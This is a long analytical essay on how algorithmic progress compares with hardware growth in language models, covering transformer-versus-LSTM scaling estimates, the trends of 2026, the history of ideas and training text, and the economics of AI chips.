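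These gains are modest, and multiplying them together overstates the total. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading kind of language network before 2017, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from an LSTM to an early transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold advantage for the modern transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much the newer engine had contributed.

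Three other improvements were too hard to test at this size, so their estimates come from other studies. Mixture of experts, which runs only a few sections of the network for each token, reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 2. Better-chosen training text reduces it by a factor of at most 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens by about 1.6. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a factor of 76, about 1/290 of the 22,000 figure.

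### Why the transformer gains more on large computers

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each kind from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. The loss above the floor fell as compute to the power −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the transformer. At these rates, halving that loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with the LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with the transformer.

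By the formula above, the gain then grows as C to the power 0.28, so it nearly doubles each time compute grows tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gap at a loss of 5.3 and a 29-fold gap at a loss of 4.4. They estimated a gap of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017, when the transformer appeared. An early transformer, without the newer parts, had almost the same steepness as a modern one (0.089), so those parts seem to help about equally at every scale.

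In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues reached a similar figure from published results on translation. The original transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train and did at least as well as an older system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a 23-fold gain. A larger transformer matched a rival that used about 50 times as much compute. Both figures probably overstate the transformer's advantage, because the older systems were ensembles of several networks, which use a lot more compute for a little more accuracy.

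Sanderson and colleagues also tested individual improvements on small models. Those they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold, while those they expected to need a lot of compute made the smallest models worse. Josephson, who worked on the study, writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the larger gains of 10- to 50-fold have come from methods that need scale. But the team's test model had only about 165 million weights, and they relied on the literature for bigger models.

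Gundlach and colleagues identify a second improvement that matters more at scale, a better way to divide compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger network. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that network size and the amount of text should grow equally. Following the older advice wastes little compute on small runs but more and more on large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the newer advice reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

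For a run of that size, they estimate the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer at 352-fold, and that from all the improvements which help equally at every scale at 2.6-fold. The product is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360, allowing for rounding.

The two improvements that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in factors of ten. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, but much closer to it than 76 is.

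The figure of 3,360 relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer tested had 29 million weights and took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the curves have to continue for nearly five more factors of ten. If the difference in steepness were 25 per cent larger or smaller, the figure could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large transformers well, and far less time on large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and may therefore understate the transformer's advantage, because its ability to look directly at any earlier word should help more in long texts.

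### The transformer on a 1989 supercomputer

Estimating the gain at the scale of the 1980s requires no such extrapolation, because IBM's GF11 could have done at most about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of training in a year, which is near the top of the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured. The next table applies their fitted curves to this and other amounts of compute. The middle column gives f(C) as defined above. The last column gives how many times as much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with compute C. That ratio grows faster than f(C), as C to the power b/a − 1, or about 0.39.

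| Compute C, in FLOP | Saving from matching an LSTM trained with C | Extra needed for an LSTM to match a transformer trained with C |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7-fold | 15-fold |
| 10¹⁷ | 14-fold | 37-fold |
| 1.7 × 10¹⁷ (GF11 for a year) | 16-fold | 46-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 26-fold | 91-fold |
| 1.3 × 10²² (notable model of 2023) | 360-fold | 3,600-fold |

At GF11's scale, the transformer would therefore have needed about one-sixteenth as much computing as the LSTM, matching a year of LSTM training in a little over three weeks. If the transformer had also trained for a year, the LSTM would have needed 46 years to catch up. By Schmidhuber's rule that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, these savings equal six to eight years of hardware progress. Adding the full estimates for mixture of experts, better text and better tokens raises this to 11 to 13 years, though some of those methods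 may save much less computing on such a small run.

The same curves can be used to estimate how well old algorithms would do on new hardware, and new algorithms on old hardware. An H100 running for a year at 40 per cent of its rated speed does about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which happens to match the 2023 run in the last row of the previous table. The next table gives the perplexity each combination would reach on ordinary web text, where the lowest achievable perplexity is about 7.

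| | GF11 for a year | One H100 for a year |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 108 | 25 |
| Transformer | 58 | 14 |

In 1989, one modern chip would have improved language models much more than the transformer would have. An LSTM on one H100 would need less than six hours to outperform a transformer trained for a year on GF11. The H100 figures rely on the long extrapolation, and an LSTM would probably leave much of the chip idle because it has to read tokens in order. But even at a tenth of the assumed speed, it would reach a perplexity of about 31.

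A small gain might also have been hard to notice. If the two curves are extended to lower compute, they meet at around 10¹³ FLOP, about ten times the compute of Warp's road-following job. This point is well outside the measured range, but it is consistent with Karpathy's finding that a transformer did worse than the 1989 digit reader at the same small size.

This comparison understates how much algorithms have improved since 1989, because the LSTM dates only from 1997 and Gundlach and colleagues trained it with AdamW, modern tokens and a well-chosen amount of text. A researcher in 1989 would have used an older kind of recurrent network, which has trouble learning from words far back in the text. Nobody has measured how much compute such a network would need to match even an LSTM. If its loss stopped falling before it reached the LSTM's, no amount of compute would be enough. The factor of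 16 is therefore a good estimate of the transformer's gain over the best network of the late 1990s, and a lower limit on what today's knowledge would have added in 1989.

It also covers only how much the transformer would have helped on that year's computers. Researchers who had the transformer in 1989 would have gained more from it as computers got faster, and by 2005 they could have trained GPT-2.

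### Faster gains since 2023

Gundlach and colleagues' study stops at 2023. In the evidence for later years, algorithms account for more of the progress, because that evidence includes what developers do after a model has learned to predict text. The main addition is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), on which Anson Ho also worked, puts models on a single scale of capability even if they took different tests. By combining these scores with estimates of training compute, Epoch AI found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for training grows 4.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for about 55 per cent of the combined growth, up from 38 per cent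 in Ho and colleagues' earlier study. "Algorithms" here covers everything except the amount of training compute, including better data.

The rate depends heavily on what we measure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold progress a year by tracking the least compute that any model used to reach a given level of capability. This measures how quickly later developers can catch up with an existing capability. They may do so partly by training on the output of stronger models, and the estimate doesn't count the compute that went into those models. We can infer little from it about how fast anyone could have reached the capability for the first time.

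In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays Anthropic's clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. MIT FutureTech's round figure for Claude Opus is therefore too high for most of that year's Claude models.

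Kaplan also compared loss with capability, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that three Claude models, from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. OpenAI's models differ even more.

| OpenAI model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
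|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text, but o1 and o3, which had learned to reason at length before answering, scored higher. This is strong evidence that a new method can raise capability a great deal even when the underlying model is no better at predicting text. However, reinforcement learning itself takes compute, and a model that reasons at length needs more compute for every answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models raised capability about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, but made the models substantially more expensive to run.

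### The fall in loss during 2026

Text prediction itself then began to improve much faster. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of the company's models since 2022, measured on its unpublished code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If loss follows a power curve and compute grows steadily, each year's fall should be smaller than the last, so something besides ordinary scaling must have changed.

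The steep fall in loss could have come from better algorithms, a sudden increase in compute, or both. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI doing some of the research. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that the delayed research and unused compute then took effect together. This would explain both the long flat stretch and the steep fall. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have affected the comparison. The loss figures show that progress sped up, but not how much of it came from algorithms.

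Evidence from Anthropic is more direct, though outsiders can check less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks with clear measures of success. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and ruled out additional compute as the cause. METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

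### How algorithms can matter little in 1989 and a lot in 2026

Kaplan's claim and Gundlach and colleagues' results are about different amounts of compute. On GF11, the transformer would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 16. On a run of the size common in 2023, it cuts the compute needed by a factor of hundreds, or thousands if we include later refinements. Most of that increase came from developers buying more chips rather than from further inventions.

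Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* separates the two effects, starting from somewhat higher figures than those above. As compute grew between 2017 and 2025, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient. If every training run had been held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they would have become only 155 times more efficient. Counted in factors of ten, about half of the measured algorithmic progress would have disappeared without the larger computers. That half required both better algorithms and more compute, so, as with Lewontin's wall, it can't be credited to either alone.

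The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at about twice that of a plain transformer. An estimate of total algorithmic progress measured against the methods of 2012 therefore keeps rising for years after an invention, simply because people use the invention on larger machines.

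This would undermine Kaplan's claim about recent years only if the yearly comparisons had the same fault. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show that the error is small over one year. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model. The gain appears to be

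10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3.

If the company instead tries the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, and the older methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, the gain is 2.5-fold. Growth in compute has then exaggerated the progress by only about a third. Over a decade in which compute grows a million-fold, the same kind of error can be much larger. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. If so, Kaplan is probably right that new methods produced most of the recent progress.

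Those methods would still have been of little use in 1989. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already sometimes gets right. If a model solves a programming problem once in ten attempts, a hundred attempts give it about ten successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in a billion, it has almost nothing to learn from, however good the learning rule. Forethought thinks these methods probably work badly below a certain scale, but nobody has measured their gain across different amounts of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer. By the curves above, GF11 could have reached a perplexity of 58 at best in a year. A model at that level does not write coherent paragraphs, let alone working programs.

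## Whether the ideas and the data needed cheap computing first

The comparisons so far assume that hardware and algorithms can change independently. Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson of MIT FutureTech disagree, because they think algorithms and data are both "downstream of compute". They argue that with faster computers, researchers would have found the missing methods sooner, and the training text would have existed sooner too. If so, part of the algorithms' contribution was due to hardware.

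Brown and Fogelson argue that a powerful computer produces impressive results, which help researchers see which directions are promising and bring people and money into the field. Dynomight describes a similar loop for language models, in which cheaper computing allowed more ambitious experiments, good results attracted researchers, and their ideas led to better results, which attracted more.

Their main evidence is that many of the central ideas are old, but this supports only part of the claim. Somebody who thought of a method in 1970 did so without cheap computing, but researchers may still have needed cheap computing to find out that this method, out of hundreds, was the one to pursue.

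### Six ideas and how long they waited

| Idea | Published | Computing for an early demonstration | Practical use | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words from counts | 1948 | A book and a pencil | IBM's speech research, 1970s | about 25 years |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | Minutes on a research computer of the early 1960s | Mid-1980s | about 15 years |
| Convolutional network | 1980; with backpropagation for images, 1989 | Three days on a workstation | Reading cheques, 1990s; winning image contests, 2011 | under 10 years; 22 years |
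| LSTM | 1997 | Small artificial tasks on a workstation | Handwriting contests, 2009; phones, 2015 | 12 to 18 years |
| Attention | 2014 | About five days on a graphics card | Google Translate, 2016 | 2 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | One machine with eight GPUs | GPT-2, 2019; GPT-3, 2020 | 2 to 3 years |

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) generated imitation English by hand. He opened a book at random and wrote down a word, then read from another page until he found the same word, and copied the word after it. Repeating this gave passages such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this". The next step was to choose each word from the two before it, but Shannon did not attempt this because the labour "becomes enormous". He would have had to search for pairs of words, and a pair like "frontal attack" may not turn up again in a whole shelf of books.

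Counting every three-word sequence in 100 million words might take a thousand instructions per word, which a 1970s computer running at 1 MIPS could execute in about a day. So in the 1970s, Shannon's method was limited more by a lack of text than by computer speed.

Backpropagation was probably not very hard to discover, since several people came close to it or found it independently. Schmidhuber lists Henry Kelley's 1960 forerunner in control theory, Linnainmaa's general method of 1970, and Paul Werbos's 1982 proposal to train neural networks with that method. Yet backpropagation came into general use only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their experiments in 1986.

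Those experiments did not need the computers of 1986. In one, a small network learned to tell whether a row of six ones and zeros was symmetrical. It took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows, or roughly 10 million operations, which a research computer of the early 1960s could have done in a few minutes. Slow machines are therefore not why nobody ran this experiment in 1970. Schmidhuber notes that by 1985 computing was about 1,000 times cheaper than in 1970 and that the richer laboratories had just got desktop computers. It is easier to try an odd idea on a computer in your own office than on a mainframe shared with a whole university. But somebody also had to see that the general method Linnainmaa had published for calculating slopes would be useful for neural networks.

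The lack of a learning rule delayed convolutional networks before hardware did. Kunihiko Fukushima's design of 1979 and 1980 already had the basic arrangement of layers, but he did not train it with backpropagation. Alex Waibel combined the two for speech in 1987, and LeCun's team did so for images in 1989. The hardware explanation fits the second delay much better, which lasted until networks of this kind began to win image contests in 2011. AlexNet's training run would have taken LeCun's typical workstation of the 1990s about 1,500 years. The world's fastest supercomputer of 1997 could have done the same arithmetic in under a week, but a student with an unfashionable idea would not have been given access to it. By 2012, that much computing had become cheap enough for a student to use.

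The LSTM came from a mathematical analysis by Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Schmidhuber's, who worked out in 1991 why recurrent networks fail to learn from words far back in a text. Backpropagation multiplies the slope by another factor at every step back. If each factor is 0.9, a hundred steps shrink the slope to about 0.00003 of its original size, and if each is 1.1, they make it almost 14,000 times larger. The LSTM avoids this by carrying a value forward with a factor close to one. Schmidhuber recalls in *Deep Learning* (2019) that reviewers rejected the first LSTM paper in 1995.

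He also writes that computing had to become 1,000 times cheaper between his group's language experiments of the early 2000s and Google Translate's switch to LSTMs in 2016. That is probably true, but his students also improved the method. They added a gate that lets the network discard stored information, and in 2006 they found a way to train it without labels showing which stretch of sound belongs to which letter. Running the 1997 LSTM on 2016 computers would not have produced the system Google used.

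A lack of cheap computing hardly delayed attention and the transformer. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention for translation in 2014. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the 2017 transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. In 2005, BlueGene/L could have done this in under five days at the speed it reached in its metal simulation. The supercomputer of 1990, running at a quarter of its rated speed, would have needed about 1,700 years. Schmidhuber dates a simplified form of the transformer to his own work in 1991. If we accept this, the idea came a quarter of a century before the hardware that made it useful, although he has an obvious interest in the earlier date.

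The waits get shorter over time, as we would expect if ideas pile up until computing catches up with them. But the field had far more people and money in 2017 than in 1970, so good ideas spread faster. The list is also biased because it contains only ideas that eventually succeeded, and nobody keeps a similar list of old ideas that researchers tried on fast computers and found useless.

### What small experiments can miss

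Cheap computing plays a more direct role in choosing between ideas when their benefits depend on the size of the network, because a small experiment can give the wrong answer. The two methods that made Sanderson and colleagues' smallest model worse both change attention. One makes parts of the network share stored signals, and the other makes the network look at only some of the earlier words. They cut training efficiency to 0.67 and 0.52 of the original on a network of about 50 million weights, but only to 0.93 and 0.96 on one of about 110 million. A laboratory with only the smaller network would have dropped both ideas. The evidence is modest, since neither change helped at the larger size and two sizes cannot establish a trend.

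Other ideas work on networks of any size, which is a problem for Brown and Fogelson's argument. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network for each input, raised efficiency 1.84-fold on the smaller network and 1.42-fold on the larger. Its inventors demonstrated it in 2016 on an LSTM, which needed only about 60 per cent as many training steps with it as without it. Sanderson and colleagues say this demonstration required no advance in computing.

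Karpathy's improved digit reader is an even better example, because it would have trained in 12 days on LeCun's workstation and some of its parts were old. Schmidhuber traces the simpler rule for each unit to Fukushima in 1969, and finds a forerunner of dropout in a 1990 proposal by Stephen Hanson. So around 1990 the machine was fast enough and much of the method was in print, but nobody combined the parts.

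Cheaper computing would probably have helped researchers find combinations that worked. A researcher who gets one result every three days can try about 120 combinations a year, and most will fail. Still, people could have carried out this search with the computers they had, if more of them had been interested.

### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to measure how much computing it takes to develop new methods. He listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and for each one added up the computation used in the experiments reported in the original paper. Where the papers gave enough detail, he also recorded the combined speed of the chips. He then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a legal limit on computing.

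About half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied could have been developed under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half under a cap of eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that such caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This is weaker evidence than it first seems that ideas don't need much hardware. Eight H100s run at about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, some 28 times as fast as BlueGene/L in November 2005. That limit looks strict in 2025, but nobody could have come close to it twenty years earlier. The next table applies older limits to the 23 innovations for which Barnett gives the hardware's speed.

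| Limit on speed | FLOP/s | Innovations that fit, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 14 |
| BlueGene/L, 2005, theoretical maximum | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 6 |
| Supercomputer of 1990 | 3 × 10⁹ | 0 |

The six include the transformer and AdamW. Even the slowest hardware on Barnett's list was about 1,500 times as fast as the 1990 supercomputer.

These figures overstate how much ideas depend on hardware, because they record what researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. The computation used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and people with more chips tend to run bigger experiments. Seven of the nine innovations that exceed the eight-chip limit are also ways of spreading one training run over many chips. Researchers with only eight chips would have had no use for them, because the problem they solve comes from having many chips.

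Barnett's count is also biased in the opposite direction, because it could include only the experiments that appeared in successful papers. He notes that the failed experiments behind them may have taken much more computation. The count also leaves out the earlier work that each idea built on. The transformer drew on three years of other people's work on attention, and none of that computation is included in the 4 × 10¹⁹.

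Economists have asked whether more researchers could make up for less computing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. A value above 1 means people and computing can replace each other fairly easily, while a value near 0 means adding one is almost useless without adding the other.

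Whitfill and Wu's first model gave 2.58. Their second, which assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models, gave −0.10, effectively zero. So the same data support opposite answers. The second result is particularly fragile because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing and assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a firm can run, so the data can't show what happens when that number changes.

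The question is still open. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes the strongest form of the FutureTech view, that computing for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of such computing only as a possible bottleneck. Neither paper is much evidence about 1970, when the whole field consisted of a few laboratories.

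### IBM's search for text

Training text is a third input, and for decades very little of it was machine-readable. Robert Mercer joined IBM's speech recognition group in 1972. In *Twenty Years of Bitext* (Brown and Mercer, 2013), a talk with his colleague Peter Brown, he described how the group looked for English text to build a statistical model like Shannon's.

The IBM group wanted a collection of ordinary sentences that used only a thousand different words. IBM's manuals used too many different words, and so did the Voice of America's broadcasts in simplified English. The group then hired two typists to copy out children's books, including *Tom Sawyer* and the Hardy Boys, but gave up after about a million words because the books also used too many different words. Finally, they found a set of laser patents that the US Patent Office had already put on a computer. They collected much more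 text over the following years.

| Source | Words |
|---|---|
| Laser patents | 1.5 million |
| Letters of the physicist Richard Garwin | about 2 million |
| Associated Press news | 20 million |
| American Printing House for the Blind | 60 million |
| Testimony from the government's antitrust case against IBM | 100 million |
| Canadian parliamentary record, in English and French | over 100 million |

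The testimony existed only because the US government had sued IBM in 1969. IBM filled a huge room with hundreds of operators who typed the testimony onto punched cards. John Cocke, a senior IBM researcher, judged how broad a collection of text was by checking whether it contained "hacksaw", "pickle" and a third word that Mercer had forgotten, and only the testimony contained all three.

According to The Walrus, a Canadian magazine, the parliamentary record, known as Hansard, covered fourteen years of debates. Cocke heard about it from a stranger on a plane. The speech group used only the English half until 1987 or 1988, when Brown and Mercer tried matching it with the French half while their boss was on holiday. They had wanted to do this earlier. For at least part of the 1980s, then, they had the text and the computers for statistical translation but not the time to try it.

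The result was Candide, a program that translated French into English. It treated a French sentence as an English one that had passed through a noisy channel and come out garbled. To translate the French sentence f, it looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(f given e) × P(e).

The first factor, which the program learned from matched sentences, is high if the English has the right meaning. The second is high if the English sounds natural. It uses Shannon's word prediction, with each word predicted from the two before it.

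MIT FutureTech dates Candide to 1988, but *Whether Something Works* gives that as the year IBM first presented the method. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) describes the program as being in its fifth year. Training its translation model on 2.2 million pairs of sentences, mostly from Hansard, took fifteen IBM workstations about ten days. At 10 million operations a second each, the workstations would have done roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations. A research computer of the early 1960s would have needed about 40 years to do the same work. The CDC 6600, a supercomputer that Mercer had used as a student, could do a million multiplications a second and would have needed about four years.

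Even this much text provided few examples of most three-word sequences. Candide's training text contained 75 million different ones, and 71 per cent of them occurred only once. For sequences that were not in the text, the program had to rely on counts of word pairs and single words.

### When there was enough text

IBM's English collections in the table total roughly 230 million words. At six characters a word, GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text contain nearly 7 billion words, about 30 times as many.

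The web closed this gap quickly. Steve Lawrence and Lee Giles estimated in 1999 that it had about 800 million public pages with 6 terabytes of text, 150 times as much as GPT-2 used. Most of those pages would have been poor training material, and OpenAI's method of choosing pages for GPT-2, which was to take links that Reddit users had recommended, wasn't possible until Reddit started in 2005. But a sponsor in 1999 could have discarded 99 pages in 100 and still had enough text. The late 1990s are therefore a reasonable date for when there was enough text to train a model like GPT-2.

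In 2007 a team at Google reported language models trained on up to two trillion words and symbols, mostly from the web. That is about 200 times as much text as GPT-2 was trained on, and nearly seven times the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used for GPT-3. Like Shannon's, these models still counted short sequences of words. Google could evidently have collected enough text for GPT-2 in 2005, which dynomight's reader doubted.

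Enough text to train GPT-2 and GPT-3 existed before the hardware did. For GPT-2, there was enough text by about 1999 and a capable computer by 2005. For GPT-3, there was enough text by about 2007 and a capable computer, the Titan supercomputer, by 2012. A lack of text was therefore probably not what held language models back from the late 1990s onwards.

Brown and Fogelson are right that the web depended on cheap computers. Hundreds of millions of people had to own one before they could fill the web with writing, and storage had to be cheap enough to keep what they wrote. Libraries had plenty of text on paper, but scanning it into digital text requires software that recognises printed letters, which is a form of AI.

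The alternative was to type the text, which would have been affordable for GPT-2. Its seven billion words would fill fewer than 90,000 books. At 50 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year, typing them would take about 1,100 person-years and cost some $23 million at an assumed annual wage of $20,000. IBM's hundreds of operators produced only 100 million words, which suggests that the real cost could be several times higher. A government could still have paid that in 1991, so the sponsor with ten thousand CNAPS boards could also have bought the missing text.

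Typing in the training text by hand stops being feasible as models grow. GPT-3's text would have taken nearly 40,000 person-years to type. The 30 trillion tokens assumed earlier for a small model of 2026 would take almost 4 million person-years. They are equivalent to about 280 million books, roughly twice Google's 2010 count of all the different books in the world. Text on that scale exists only because billions of people write on cheap computers. The programs from which language models learned to write software also exist only because computers became cheap, since few people wrote programs until they had their own computer.

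## What companies and governments had reason to fund

AI researchers came to depend on cheap computers that they had not paid to develop. Chip makers designed the processors for offices and homes, and for decades those processors improved so fast that hardly anyone could make money from a special chip for AI.

### A chip with a tenfold lead

Suppose a company spends three years building a chip that runs neural networks ten times as fast as today's general-purpose processors, at the same price. If general-purpose processors double in speed every 18 months, they will be four times as fast by the time the chip goes on sale. The chip will then be only 2.5 times as fast as they are, and they will catch up two years later.

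The company's return on its special chip therefore depends on how quickly general-purpose chips improve. According to US government figures cited in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018), the performance per dollar of general-purpose chips rose by 48 per cent a year from 2000 to 2004 and by less than 10 per cent a year after 2008. The table shows what happens to the same special chip at each rate.

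| Yearly improvement in general-purpose chips | Lead when the special chip goes on sale | Time on sale before the lead disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 59 per cent (doubling every 18 months) | 2.5 | 2 years |
| 48 per cent (2000 to 2004) | 3.1 | 3 years |
| 10 per cent (upper limit after 2008) | 7.5 | 21 years |

Calculation as a whole has kept getting cheaper much faster than 10 per cent a year, but mainly on graphics processors and other accelerators.

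The example slightly understates the special chip's advantage, because its designers can plan for the manufacturing methods of the year in which they will sell it. They would start with a bigger lead, but would have to pay for a new design every few years to keep it. At Hooker's figure of $30 million to $80 million per design, a company must add $3,000 to $8,000 to the price of each chip if it sells 10,000, but only $3 to $8 if it sells 10 million. Chips cost less to design in 1990, but makers of neural-network chips had few customers.

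*The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (The Next Platform, 2019) describes Thompson and Spanuth's model of when a specialised chip breaks even. The model has four inputs: the fixed cost of designing the chip, the number sold, its speedup over ordinary processors, and the rate at which those processors improve. In 1990, only the speedup favoured building a chip for AI.

When a general-purpose product improves slowly, manufacturers switch to specialized ones, as they did with electric motors. Around 1917, Hamilton-Beach sold a household motor for $11.50 that could drive several different appliances, while a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35. General-purpose motors never became both powerful and cheap, so manufacturers now put a different motor in each appliance. Computing moved toward general-purpose products instead. When the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a calculator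 chip in 1969, Intel designed a processor that could run any program. Each generation of these processors attracted new buyers, whose purchases funded the next, and Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories in the ten years to 2018.

McCarthy wrote that many researchers had invented machines they hoped would be intelligent in some new way, but that they usually simulated these machines on a computer and came to doubt that the real ones were worth building. Companies had spent many billions of dollars making computers faster, so a new machine had to be very fast to outperform a computer simulating it.

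### Special machines that lost to ordinary ones

In the early 1980s several new companies sold expensive computers designed to run programs written in Lisp. Customers used them mainly for expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have collected from human specialists. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, ordinary workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, soon undermined this business. Cheaper hardware was only part of the problem, because buyers also began to doubt how flexible expert systems were.

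Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, went bankrupt in 1994, after its defence funding ran out. The training speeds that Zhang and colleagues and later programmers reached on the machine suggest that it suited neural networks well, although Hooker counts it among computers designed for logic programs and poorly suited to them. But too few customers wanted to train networks on it. The company's last major model, from 1991, already used the same family of standard processors as Sun's workstations.

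Hooker argues that the neural chips of the 1990s died out because they were expensive to redesign and had no consumer market. This fits the experience of users who found that such machines ran small networks little faster than a workstation did.

Neuromorphic chips later had the same trouble, except that they were now competing with other chips for neural networks. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2017 that TrueNorth had about 130 users, at some 40 universities and research centres. Deep learning needs only simple arithmetic, which Nvidia and other large companies could provide with conventional circuits that engineers already had the tools and training to use. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, argued that TrueNorth's energy advantage disappeared after accounting for its lower accuracy. Dally was judging a competitor's chip, and TrueNorth came close to the best accuracy on several tests.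 But customers needed a large advantage to justify learning a new way of programming, and neuromorphic companies could not yet show one.

### IBM's retreat around 1960

IBM was well placed to fund AI in the 1950s. It made the computers, and Nathaniel Rochester's group was already using them to simulate nerve cells, prove theorems in geometry and play chess. The company then largely withdrew from AI, and the reasons are poorly documented.

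The firmest evidence is an internal IBM report of about 1960 that opposed broad support for AI. The National Research Council mentions the report without quoting it, and adds that work on chess and draughts continued. But McCarthy, who had been a consultant to Rochester's group, said in *An Interview with John McCarthy* (Aspray, 1989) that IBM carried out a "purge" of AI in 1959 and did no official work on it until 1983. He blamed a philosopher at the company who thought AI could never succeed, and said IBM had also "allegedly" worried about its image.

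The story about IBM's image is mostly anecdotal. *Human Ambivalence Toward AI*, an article from Taiwan's NCCU, quotes a version from Pamela McCorduck's history of AI. In that version, stockholders asked IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., why the company was wasting money on games, and sales executives feared that customers would find clever machines threatening. IBM's salespeople therefore described the computer as a "quick moron". The story may well be true, since McCarthy remembered a similar motive, but neither account comes from IBM's own records.

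McCarthy's dates also depend on what counts as AI. From 1972, IBM employed Robert Mercer and others to work on speech recognition, and their methods were much closer to today's language models than any of the work IBM had dropped in 1959.

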